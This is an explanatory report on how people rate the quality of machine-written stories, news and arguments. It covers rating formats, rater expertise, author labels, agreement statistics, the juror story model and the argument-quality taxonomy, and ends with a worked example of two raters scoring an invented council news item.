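# Human ratings of narrative and argument quality in long machine-generated text

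## How human rating of machine-written text works

In human rating of machine-written text, people read news articles, stories, essays or arguments written by a computer program and score their quality. The program today is nearly always a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers use the scores to rank models, to compare models with human writers, and to check cheaper, automatic grading methods. They call the people who score the text annotators, judges, evaluators or raters; this report uses "rater" for all of them.

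*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) is a small study with all the usual parts. Park and Han analyzed the scores of 30 argumentative essays in Korean. Students wrote six, and four language models wrote the other 24 from prompts (written instructions) that asked for an essay at elementary-, middle- or high-school level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 qualities, called dimensions, such as spelling and sufficiency of evidence. The points added up to 100, with 40 for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. Park and Han averaged the three raters' totals for each essay and then averaged across essays. The students' essays averaged 53.44 and the models' essays 71.79.

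The 18.35-point gap does not prove that the models wrote better. Nearly half of it, 8.19 points, came from correct spelling and a suitably formal register, and the model essays received the maximum spelling score in all 72 ratings. The students had the highest or joint-highest average on creativity and on natural Korean phrasing, although the raters agreed poorly with one another on those two criteria. The models date from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date, but a total score can still hide which criteria produced it.

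### Why researchers ask people

For decades, the cheap alternative to human rating has been to count words. Measures such as BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE calculate how many words and short phrases the machine's text shares with a reference text that a person wrote for the same task. This works tolerably for translation, because two good translations of a sentence should look alike. But as Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel point out in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, two good stories written from the same prompt may look very different. Likewise, two competent reporters at the same council meeting may lead with different facts and share hardly a phrase. Overlap can also be high when the meaning is wrong, since "the minister denied the charge" and "the minister did not deny the charge" share most of their words.

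*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) reports that BLEU and METEOR correlate poorly with human judgments of stories, and that newer measures that use neural networks to compare meaning do better but still fit human standards badly. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues add that similarity to a reference text cannot capture fine-grained qualities such as faithfulness to the supplied facts.

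A more recent alternative is the automated judge, a language model that scores text in place of a person. Chhun and colleagues tried this on 1,056 stories that people had already scored on six dimensions. The models' ratings matched the human ones very closely when ranking story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. People are still needed because the only way to find out how well an automated judge works is to compare its scores with human ones, so any fault in the human ratings affects the check.

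*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people judged medium or long machine-written text. Only about half described the guidelines given to raters or justified their choice of rating dimensions. None calculated in advance how many texts they would need to detect a difference. The reviewers gave credit for any mention of a reporting item, however brief, so actual practice is probably worse than these figures suggest.

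### The choices every study makes

The most basic choice is what the rater does with the text. On a rating scale, the rater scores one text on a fixed set of ordered points, often 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two texts and picks the better one, and ranking extends this to three or more. Mei and colleagues found that the most common format was a two-way judgment such as yes or no, used in 26 percent of papers. Pairwise comparison and survey-style scales with a few labeled points each appeared in 22 percent, other numeric scales in 21 percent and ranking in 3 percent.

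Raters using scales tend to put most items near the middle. Where a dimension is easy, as spelling was for the models in the Korean study, scores cluster at the top and raters can't mark one essay above another. Pairwise comparison avoids this, but a text can win simply because the other one was terrible. Ranking is difficult when texts are nearly tied. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ranking with scale scoring on summaries and found ranking more reliable for coherence but not for repetition, perhaps because raters had to order summaries that barely differed in how much they repeated themselves.

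Some researchers combine scores for individual texts with comparisons between pairs. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters read 50 pairs of texts and scored each text from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. In a separate exercise on 30 pairs, raters gave only a preference. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) showed raters two texts side by side but collected a separate score for each. Raters were told that a prompt has no single correct continuation, that equal scores were fine, and that they should not try to work out which system wrote which text. Kasner and colleagues favor a different task, in which raters mark the exact words where something goes wrong and name the fault. An overall score is enough to rank systems, but a writer or engineer who wants to fix a text needs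 to know where it failed.

Then there is the matter of who rates. Researchers may use lay readers, often crowd workers whom they pay through an online platform, or they may look for experts. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' review that describe their raters, half used people they called domain experts, 31 percent used students, and 13 percent used the papers' own authors. The choice can decide the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of top American creative-writing programs and three language models write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, 28 raters with the same graduate training preferred the human passage on writing quality by odds of nearly eight to one. A group of 516 college-educated general readers, answering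 the same question, preferred the machine's by odds of almost two to one. (Some of the expert raters had written passages for the study, though nobody judged their own.)

Lay and expert raters can disagree without either group being wrong. Lay raters in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) mostly explained their choices by saying that a text flowed well or was easy to follow, which are reasonable things to want from prose. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) pooled five public datasets and found that readers fall into clusters with different priorities, closely tied to expertise. One cluster, largely lay readers, valued accessible text with varied vocabulary. These clusters help explain why studies of the same kind of machine writing keep reaching conflicting results.

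Reading time and budgets also limit passage length. Chakrabarty and colleagues capped passages at 450 words, arguing that voice and style already show at that length and that the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words. The cap is defensible for judging style, but it leaves plot untested. At the extreme, raters in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) saw only the first 35 words of each text. Real web text ranked third out of 13 sources, behind two machine generators, though the order at the top is uncertain because each generator had only 41 to 49 comparisons. Thirty-five words are enough to judge grammar and fluency but far too few to judge whether a narrative is coherent.

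Finally, researchers decide what to tell raters about authorship. A text's source is the person or model that wrote it. Its label is what the researchers tell raters about the source, and it may be false. In blind rating, raters get no label. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), for example, three raters scored stories without knowing whether people or models had written them, and the human stories scored higher than the model stories on all four dimensions.

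Researchers hide authorship from raters because knowing who wrote a text can change its ratings. In the first experiment in *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by a person or an AI system. Regardless of the true author, half were told that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI story higher in quality, but they also rated stories higher when the label said "human." *Know Your Author* (2026) found no clear effect of labels. Average ratings were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and these differences could be due to chance.

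Raters may form an opinion about a text's source even when it is unlabeled. The Korean undergraduates were not told who had written each essay, but they had learned the sources of an earlier batch and then helped design the score sheet. They also wrote down a guess about each essay's source while scoring it. Park and Han therefore do not claim to have separated the quality of the essays from the raters' guesses.

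Raters disagree in every study design, so studies use several and average their scores. Three is the most common number in Mei and colleagues' review. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same text the same score, corrected for chance. Two people who choose between texts by tossing coins will agree half the time, which counts as zero, and perfect agreement counts as one. On the writing quality of passages that models wrote from instructions, Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts reached 0.41 and their general readers 0.08, barely above chance. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that agreement may be low because the task is badly defined or because the texts do not differ in ways that raters reliably notice, and that some disagreement is normal among readers.

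Average scores can be steady even when individual scores are not. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found that raters agreed little on single summaries, but that scores for whole systems were consistent when averaged over many raters. Three raters are not many, though. Only 46 percent of the papers Mei and colleagues examined reported how well their raters agreed.

### Three questions behind one score

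Researchers and journalists often use one average rating to answer three questions that need different evidence: whether a text is good, whether it is as good as a person's, and whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote it.

A score such as 71.79 can be interpreted only alongside the score sheet that produced it. Park and Han's Korean sheet gave half its points to expression, while the national writing framework it drew on gives expression 10 points out of 45. The models stayed ahead when Park and Han tried other weightings, so the order was fairly robust.

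A study that compares machine-written text with people's writing needs a human baseline, the human-written texts it uses for comparison. The result depends heavily on who wrote them. In the Korean study, the models led elementary-school students by 24.75 points and high-school students by 8.63. These figures are rough because there were two student essays at each level, but the lead unsurprisingly shrank as the students got older. Chakrabarty and colleagues set a much harder test by recruiting trained writers and giving them the same assignment as the models. A headline that AI writes "as well as humans" could be based on either kind of baseline, or on whatever text the researchers found on the web.

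The third question is whether people can detect machine-written text, and most are bad at it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concluded that people on average do not distinguish AI-generated from human content reliably better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy on personal self-descriptions was 50 to 52 percent. It also cites evidence that people who use language models for their own writing every day identify machine-written nonfiction with high accuracy. A finding that "readers" could not tell therefore applies mainly to the kind of readers the study recruited.

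Readers who cannot tell machine-written text from human writing can still rate the two differently. In one experiment, readers identified the authorship of poems correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, yet rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Readers can also prefer text that is detectably machine-written. General readers preferred the passages that Chakrabarty and colleagues' models wrote from instructions, although detection software flagged 97 percent of them.

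Blind comparisons with human writing can settle whether a given group of raters prefers a model's texts to a given baseline at a given length. Experiments that change only the author label on a text measure how much of its score comes from beliefs about the author. Studies of the raters show whether a different panel would also produce a gap between two average scores. None of these studies can establish whether a highly rated argument changes anyone's mind, whether a highly rated article is accurate, or whether a model's hundredth story differs from its first. Researchers have to measure persuasion, accuracy and variety directly and check whether the ratings match.

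## The dimensions on which narratives and arguments are scored

Researchers took most of their dimensions from fields much older than language models. The most exact definitions for narratives come from psychologists who studied how jurors make sense of a trial. The most exact definitions for arguments come from logic and rhetoric, through computer scientists who wanted programs to grade arguments. A few researchers instead started from the words readers use to describe a text, and their lists are rather different.

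### How jurors judge a story

Jurors hear the facts of a case out of order. Each witness knows only part of what happened, and often nobody testifies to what the defendant was thinking. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors make sense of the evidence by building a story, a sequence of events connected by people's motives and goals. Jurors then learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits their story. The central claim of what they called the story model is that jurors decide from this story and not from the raw evidence.

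Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, define the qualities that lead a juror to accept a story. Coverage is the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence at the trial. Coherence has three components:

- Consistency: the story contradicts neither itself nor the evidence that the juror believes.
- Plausibility: the story matches what the juror knows about how things usually happen in the world.
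- Completeness: the story has all its expected parts, with few links missing or put down to coincidence.

A story is expected to include an initiating event, goals, actions, consequences and the accompanying states of mind or circumstances. Coverage and coherence determine whether a juror accepts a story. Uniqueness affects the juror's confidence, because having two coherent stories weakens belief in either.

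Interviews had already shown that jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories, but a juror might choose a verdict first and then make up a story to justify it. To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, kept the evidence the same and changed only how easily it formed a story. They played 130 college students a recording of 100 sentences summarizing a real murder trial. Fifty sentences supported a story of first-degree murder and 50 a story of self-defense. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony in court. The prosecution always went first.

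When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78 percent of the students voted guilty, compared with 31 percent when only the defense's was. With both sides in story order, 59 percent voted guilty, and with both in witness order, 63 percent did. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when they heard it in story order.

This is good evidence that an easily built story affects verdicts. It is weaker evidence about the separate qualities, because story order probably made a side's account look more consistent, plausible and complete all at once. Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. This result fits the theory awkwardly, because two easy stories ought to have left the students less sure.

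The model has known limits. Hastie and Pennington note in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that they had worked mainly on criminal trials and had not studied racially or politically charged ones. Troop (2023) adds in *Jury Decision-Making* that the model explains little about how jurors change one another's minds or how a juror's own values influence them. Raters usually read alone, so the gap about deliberation hardly matters for rating, but the gap about values does because raters have values of their own.

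### From the jury box to the news page

The four dimensions of coverage, consistency, plausibility and completeness suit news-style text because a reporter, like a juror, has to say what happened based on partial and sometimes conflicting accounts. Each dimension matches a fault an editor would recognize: leaving out a known fact (coverage), contradicting an earlier paragraph (consistency), giving someone a motive that nobody would have (plausibility), or reporting a decision without its cause (completeness).

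The story model's dimensions suit fiction less well. A novelist has no body of evidence to account for, so coverage doesn't apply. Chhun and colleagues rated short stories on dimensions including relevance to the prompt, coherence, surprise, engagement and complexity. Of these, only coherence, which they define as how much the story makes sense, is close to a dimension of the story model. Surprise can even conflict with plausibility, since an ending that matches readers' expectations is unlikely to surprise them.

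Current research on machine-written stories uses the jurors' vocabulary loosely. *Narrative Studio* (2025) uses an automated judge to score stories from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including "common sense adherence", which is close to plausibility, and "consistency", which means that parts of the story do not contradict each other. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) also scores consistency, but combines timeline, characters, tone and causal structure in a single five-point score. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), "coverage" is the percentage of a story's planned steps that a system managed to write, so a system could reach 100 percent with a story that accounts for no facts at all. The benchmark does not treat missing information as an inconsistency, which agrees with the story model, where a gap counts against completeness. Scores with the same name may therefore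 measure very different things in different studies.

A more serious problem is that a false story can do well on all four dimensions. An invented story is easy to keep consistent because the writer can choose details that fit. It may even score higher on completeness. Early reports of a real event tend to have gaps, and an honest reporter who writes that the police have not established a motive will score lower than a writer who makes one up. Readers also fill gaps without noticing. Pennington and Hastie showed a filmed murder trial to people called for jury duty, and 45 percent of the events they mentioned when explaining their verdicts had not come up in the trial, according to a column from Alaska's Geophysical Institute.

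Plausibility depends on the reader's experience. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, uses plausibility to explain why Black and white Americans reacted so differently when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, the former football star, of murdering his ex-wife and her friend. One defense story was that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie argues that Black Americans found this easier to believe because many of them, or their relatives, had bad encounters with the police. The groups disagreed because they compared the same story with different knowledge of the world, not because either was careless.

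Coverage is the only one of the four that depends on facts outside the story, so a rater who sees only the article has to guess what it left out. Even with the evidence available, coverage may not separate a true story from a false one. In the Simpson case, for example, the prosecution's story and the story that evidence was planted both explained the blood on his socks and car.

Other work on jurors supports this. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* describes a computer simulation that scored the coherence of jurors' stories. Linking the stories to the inconsistent trial testimony made them more coherent for two jurors who had reached very different verdicts. Hastie and Pennington's paper for judges warns that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion.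 Raters likely have the same habit, which would favor language models that write smooth, well-ordered prose.

Uniqueness seldom appears on score sheets, since a rater normally reads one account of each event. It would matter if raters compared two accounts of the same event, because a weak account might make the other look better than it would alone. Hastie reports an experiment in which jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defense story than after hearing none.

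### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) sets out dimensions for judging arguments, as the story model had done for narratives. It surveys theories of good argument since Aristotle and arranges the results in a taxonomy with three main dimensions, 11 sub-dimensions and an overall score, 15 in all. This taxonomy has become the standard scheme in the field.

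One argument against the death penalty is that everyone has a right to life, even murderers, and execution violates that right. The reasoning looks sound and the wording is clear, but some readers will reject the premise that murderers keep this right, and others may accept it and think that something else matters more. Whether the argument is good depends on whether one is judging its logic, its persuasiveness or its usefulness in settling the dispute.

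Cogency is the logical dimension. An argument is cogent if its premises, the reasons it offers, are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A premise is locally acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and locally relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. The premises are locally sufficient if together they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

This test is looser than the one in formal logic, where a sound argument needs true premises and a conclusion that must be true if they are. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, show why the formal test works badly here. "All cats are mammals, therefore all cats are mammals" is sound but would convince nobody who doubted it. Inferring from an "organic" sticker that an orange carries less pesticide is reasonable but fails the formal test, because someone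 may have put the sticker on the wrong orange.

Effectiveness is the rhetorical dimension. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience of the author's position or strengthens their agreement. It has five sub-dimensions:

- Credibility: the text makes its author seem worth believing.
- Emotional appeal: it creates feelings that make the audience more open to the argument.
- Clarity: it uses correct, mostly unambiguous language and avoids needless complexity and digression.
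- Appropriateness: its language supports credibility and emotion and is in proportion to the issue.
- Arrangement: it presents the issue, the arguments and the conclusion in the right order.

A rater who scores effectiveness is guessing how readers would react, which is different from measuring whether anyone changed their mind.

Reasonableness is the dialectical dimension, which means it concerns the exchange between people who disagree. An argument is reasonable if it helps resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept. The three sub-dimensions have the same names as those of cogency, but with "global" in place of "local", because they concern the argument's place in a wider debate rather than the link between its premises and conclusion. An argument has global acceptability if the audience accepts both the argument and the way it is made, global relevance if it helps people reach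 a conclusion on the issue, and global sufficiency if it answers the objections its author could have foreseen.

### Three experts and 320 arguments

Wachsmuth and colleagues tested the taxonomy on real texts. In a pilot, seven of them scored 20 online comments on all 15 dimensions, and their chance-corrected agreement was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and chose three of the seven for the main study. These three scored 320 short texts from a debate website on a three-point scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). There were ten texts for each side of 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. All three raters agreed that 304 of the texts were arguments, and the results below cover only those.

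| Dimension | Agreement of the closest pair of raters | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| **Effectiveness** | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.42 |
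| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| **Reasonableness** | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| **Overall quality** | 0.51 | – |

The agreement figures overstate how well the three raters agreed, because for each dimension Wachsmuth and colleagues reported the pair that agreed most. They also report that at least two raters gave the same score to between 87.5 and 98 percent of the texts, depending on the dimension, but three people choosing at random among three scores would produce at least one matching pair 78 percent of the time.

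The raters agreed least on emotional appeal and global sufficiency, but probably for different reasons. Many of the texts did not appeal to emotion, and 235 of the 304 received the middle score for emotional appeal. Hardly any text answered an objection, so 231 received the lowest score for global sufficiency and only one the highest. When nearly all texts deserve the same score, raters often match by chance, so a measure of agreement that corrects for chance will be low even if the raters are careful.

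Overall quality correlated most strongly with reasonableness, cogency and effectiveness. Among the sub-dimensions, local sufficiency had the highest correlation with overall quality, at 0.74, while emotional appeal, appropriateness and clarity correlated only weakly. These raters seem to have cared more about whether the reasons were adequate than about how the text was written. They were researchers who study arguments, and other readers might weigh the dimensions differently.

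The high correlations have two possible explanations. Good arguments may tend to be good in several ways at once, as one would expect from the taxonomy. Or a rater may form one overall impression of a text that influences every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the correlations are between scores that the same person gave to the same text.

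The ratings of one published example look a lot like a halo effect. The text is a rambling argument against bottled water, with faulty grammar and a claim that big companies "get 1000% of the profit". One rater gave it a 3 on 13 of the 15 dimensions, including clarity and arrangement. Another gave it a 1 for both arrangement and effectiveness.

Length may influence ratings of overall quality. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple programs to predict the three experts' average scores from features of the text. A program that used only length features, such as counts of words and sentences, predicted overall quality and reasonableness at least as well as one that used every feature. Longer arguments tended to get higher scores. An argument needs some length to make its case, but Wachsmuth and Werner say this result calls the validity of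 the scores into question. This is an obvious concern when rating text from language models, which can write at any length.

### Crowd workers, and dimensions that run together

Experts are scarce, so researchers tested whether ordinary people could use the taxonomy. Wachsmuth and other colleagues asked crowd workers to score the 304 arguments on all 15 dimensions. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), Lauscher, Ng and colleagues then repeated this with simpler guidelines on 200 of the arguments, averaging ten workers' scores for each. The workers' agreement with the original experts rose from 0.27 to 0.46 for cogency, from 0.38 to 0.48 for effectiveness, from 0.13 to 0.48 for reasonableness and from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality.

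The striking gain for reasonableness suggests that much of the trouble in the earlier attempt came from the instructions. Lauscher and colleagues simplified them by no longer asking for scores on the sub-dimensions, because even their expert raters, who had advanced degrees in linguistics, had trouble telling the 15 dimensions apart. The raters now scored only the three main dimensions and overall quality, and the sub-dimensions became questions to consider while deciding on these scores.

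Simpler instructions helped more with some kinds of text than others. Lauscher and colleagues then collected scores for 5,285 arguments from the web. Agreement between crowd workers and experts was 0.42 to 0.53 on answers from a question-and-answer site, just above 0.3 on restaurant reviews, and 0.11 to 0.21 on posts from debate forums.

Irony was a frequent cause of disagreement. One post defended censorship by arguing that if everyone repeated what "Our Leader" says, "we wouldn't need those firing squads". Three experts scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 on a five-point scale. The post is quite good satire but a hopeless defense of censorship, so raters have to decide what the author is arguing before they can score it meaningfully.

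Ivanova and Gubelmann reexamined the 2017 scores to see whether the raters had distinguished the local dimensions from the global ones. For each of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, one rater gave the local and global versions the same score on 82 to 86 percent of the texts. The other two raters' scores matched less often on some pairs, as little as 46 percent of the time, but each had one pair that matched more than 80 percent of the time.

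They found the same thing in a 2020 dataset by Lorik Dumani and Ralf Schenkel, in which two people scored short texts on only the three main dimensions. One rater gave all three the same score on 55 percent of the texts, and the other did so on 75 percent. Careful raters would sometimes do this too, since a text that hardly argues deserves a low score on every dimension, but 75 percent is hard to explain if the rater judged each dimension separately.

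In a third dataset, by Lukas Gienapp and colleagues, crowd workers compared texts in pairs, judging one dimension at a time. Excluding ties, the same text won on all three dimensions in 37 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. This low figure reflects both differences between the dimensions without the halo effect and disagreement between raters, since the three judgments on a pair often came from different people, who disagree even about a single dimension. The design offers no way to separate the two effects.

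Ivanova and Gubelmann think the definitions are partly to blame. Whether a premise is acceptable depends on the audience, and a rater who sees a single argument with no stated audience has to imagine one. They advise scoring reasonableness only when the rater knows the audience and the debate, and dropping acceptability from cogency. This advice applies to machine-written essays, which raters commonly read with only themselves in mind as the audience.

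### Disagreement as information

Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* that an argument often has no single correct score, because people with different lives and values can reach different but equally valid judgments. Averaging treats this disagreement as noise around a correct score and hides minority judgments. They want researchers to publish every rater's scores and describe who the raters were.

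The story model supports them on at least one point. If how plausible people find a story about police misconduct depends on their experience of the police, the average plausibility score mostly depends on who was on the panel.

Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found individual ratings in only 24. For 45 datasets, they found no information about the raters' age, education or any other characteristic. Only five research teams had picked raters to balance a trait such as gender or political views, and three had removed raters who disagreed with the others. English appears in 89 of the datasets, and no other language appears in more than 13.

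The weakness of the proposal is that raters also disagree because they misread, get tired or misunderstand the instructions, and Romberg and colleagues accept that not all disagreement is a matter of perspective. Published individual scores don't show the reason for a disagreement, but they let other researchers look for patterns that an average hides, such as one group of raters consistently scoring certain texts lower. Romberg and colleagues also disagreed among themselves when three of them sorted ten papers by the dimensions each paper had measured. Their average agreement across 23 categories was 0.52, about the same as the 2017 experts' agreement on overall quality.

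### Starting from readers' own words

The story model and the argument taxonomy both specify what raters should look for. Wasdahl (2024), in *Machine Credibility*, tried to find out what readers of AI-generated news look for on their own. He asked 100 people to read an article by GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and to list their thoughts and some adjectives that described the article. He drew 26 descriptive words from their answers, then asked 261 other people to read three GPT-4 articles each, on politics, finance and technology, and to rate from 1 to 5 how well each word described each article.

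Wasdahl analyzed the ratings with exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. If people who call an article "clear" also tend to call it "logical", a single underlying factor may explain both ratings. The analyst then rotates the factors to make them easier to interpret, and names them.

Wasdahl found five factors using a rotation that keeps them uncorrelated: quality, engagement, alienation, effort and coherence. He found nine in the same ratings using a rotation that lets factors correlate: credibility, prolixity, engagement, substance, clarity, alienation, complexity, effort and neutrality. Neither five nor nine is the true number of dimensions readers use, and the analyst chose the names by interpreting which words clustered together.

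Two of the factors, clarity and credibility, are also in the argument taxonomy, and coherence is in the story model. Alienation, effort and prolixity are in neither. They also seem to be missing from the earlier study of human-written news that Wasdahl uses for comparison, in which S. Shyam Sundar (1999) found four factors: quality, credibility, liking and representativeness. Wasdahl's design cannot show that machine-written news needs dimensions of its own, because he told all his readers that the articles came from ChatGPT. "Alienation" may describe how people feel about reading machine-written text and have little to do with the prose.

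Neither of Wasdahl's lists has an item for coverage. GPT-4 had only a headline and an instruction to write in the style of Reuters, and the readers had no facts to check the result against. Readers are unlikely to describe something they cannot check. Theory-based dimensions can direct raters to faults they would otherwise overlook, while factor analysis shows which distinctions raters make. If 15 scores reduce to three or four factors, a study that reports all 15 has measured fewer distinct qualities than it seems to.

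### A worked example

The following news item is invented and about 150 words long. The second paragraph contains an argument by the mayor.

> Harwick's council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge, four days after a cyclist fractured her wrist when her wheel broke through a rotten plank. Engineers had rated the bridge "poor" in 2023, but the council put off repairs and built a parking lot instead. Mayor Dana Orrell, who had championed the parking lot, said she decided to back the closure after visiting the cyclist in the hospital. Orrell argued that the bridge should stay shut for good. She said that repairs would cost $400,000, that only 60 people a day cross the footbridge, and that the road bridge is ten minutes' walk away. "We can't spend that kind of money on a shortcut." Joe Pell, who runs the bakery on Mill Lane, said a third of his customers come over the footbridge.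 The council will review the closure in March, when it sets next year's budget.

Suppose the reporter's notes contained eight facts about the bridge. The article uses six: the vote, the accident, the 2023 inspection, the delay, the price and the number of users. It leaves out that the engineers had also offered to replace just the planks for $90,000, and that the town had counted the 60 users during one week in January.

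Two careful raters, Ana and Ben, have read the notes. They score the whole article on the four narrative dimensions and only Orrell's argument on the other dimensions. Each score runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Their audience is the people of Harwick.

| Dimension | Ana | Ben | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 2 | The article uses six facts of eight. Ana gives more weight to the missing two, because both weaken the case for closure. |
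| Consistency | 3 | 2 | No facts conflict. Ben thinks that closing the bridge "for good" fits badly with a review in March. |
| Plausibility | 3 | 2 | Towns do put off repairs. Ben doubts that a hospital visit decided a politician's vote. |
| Completeness | 2 | 3 | Ben finds a cause, a motive, a decision and a next step. Ana wants to know why four members voted no. |
| **Cogency** | 2 | 2 | The reasons are relevant but the support is thin. |
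| Local acceptability | 2 | 3 | Ana distrusts a count made in January. Ben asks what residents could reasonably believe, and they have no cause for doubt. |
| Local relevance | 3 | 3 | Cost, use and the other route all bear on whether to repair the bridge. |
| Local sufficiency | 1 | 2 | The case is strong only if no cheaper repair exists. Ben thinks low use counts against even a cheap one. |
| **Effectiveness** | 2 | 2 | The figures will persuade some taxpayers and few people who use the bridge. |
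| Credibility | 1 | 2 | Orrell cites figures, but she championed the project that the council built instead of repairing the bridge. |
| Emotional appeal | 1 | 2 | The argument makes none. Ana scores that as low. Ben gives the middle score because the argument does not need one. |
| Clarity | 3 | 3 | It has one conclusion, plain words and no digression. |
| Appropriateness | 2 | 3 | Ana thinks "shortcut" belittles people who rely on the bridge. |
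| Arrangement | 3 | 3 | The conclusion comes first and the reasons follow. |
| **Reasonableness** | 1 | 2 | Ana thinks an argument that ignores the cheaper repair cannot help to settle the matter. |
| Global acceptability | 2 | 3 | Ana marks down "shortcut" again. |
| Global relevance | 3 | 3 | Residents need to know about price and use to decide. |
| Global sufficiency | 1 | 2 | Orrell does not mention local shops. Ben gives her credit for answering people who ask how they would get across. |
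| **Overall quality** | 2 | 2 | It is a clear argument with a large gap. |

Ana and Ben differ on 12 of the 19 rows, never by more than a point, and none of the differences is a mistake. Some come from the taxonomy's definitions, which don't specify whether an argument with no emotional appeal deserves a low score or a neutral one. Others come from the raters' own views, such as Ben's low opinion of politicians' motives.

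The dimensions overlap in Ana's scores. She marked the article down on coverage, local sufficiency and reasonableness for omitting the $90,000 repair, and on both appropriateness and global acceptability for the single word "shortcut". Without the notes, she and Ben would not have known about the cheaper repair, and she would probably have given higher scores, so the omission would have helped the article.

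The raters also need to know whether they are scoring Orrell's argument or the whole article. As an argument about the bridge, the article would score higher on global sufficiency, because it includes the baker's objection and Orrell's argument does not. Raters scoring the article would also judge the credibility of the reporter, or of the language model if one had written it, instead of Orrell's.

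Adding up the scores gives a misleading picture of how much the raters agree. On the 15 argument dimensions, Ana's total is 29 out of 45 and Ben's is 37, although both gave the argument a 2 overall. On the four narrative dimensions, both totals are 9 out of 12, although they scored every dimension differently.

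## How blind rating is set up and whether raters can still tell

In blind rating, removing the author's name from a text is easy, but raters can still infer the source from the topic, the length or a stray formatting mark such as an asterisk. Some can infer it from the prose alone.

### Building a fair comparison

A sound study gives people and models the same task. If reporters write about a council meeting and a model writes about space travel, a gap between their scores may come from the topic. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 models, with identical instructions, to write a creative story of at most five sentences that used three given words and avoided the obvious plot. For "stamp, letter, send", the obvious plot was stamping a letter and sending it.

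Researchers can start with existing human texts and have a model write a counterpart to each one. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, did this with published articles, giving the model each article's title, subtitle, length and publication.

Texts need to be matched for length because raters often reward it, as the earlier work on argument scores suggested. Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only stories of three to seven sentences, which left 431 of 480. This limit is loose because writers can still make each sentence longer, and the lay raters' creativity scores still depended on features such as word count. Russell and colleagues used a tighter control, a word target in the prompt. Trimming the longer text afterward is a poor substitute because it usually removes the ending.

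Researchers should next remove anything that identifies the source but isn't part of the writing. Human articles may have bylines, datelines or references to events from before chatbots existed. Machine text may have headings, asterisks or an opening line such as "Here is your story". The same cleaning rules should apply to both, because cleaning only one would give it an unfair advantage. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this well in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. Their model had picked up corrupted punctuation from web pages, so they repaired it by applying one fixed set of rules to all 180 texts, which changed 26 of them. Cleaning should leave the prose itself alone, including a model's favorite words, because otherwise raters would be judging an edited text.

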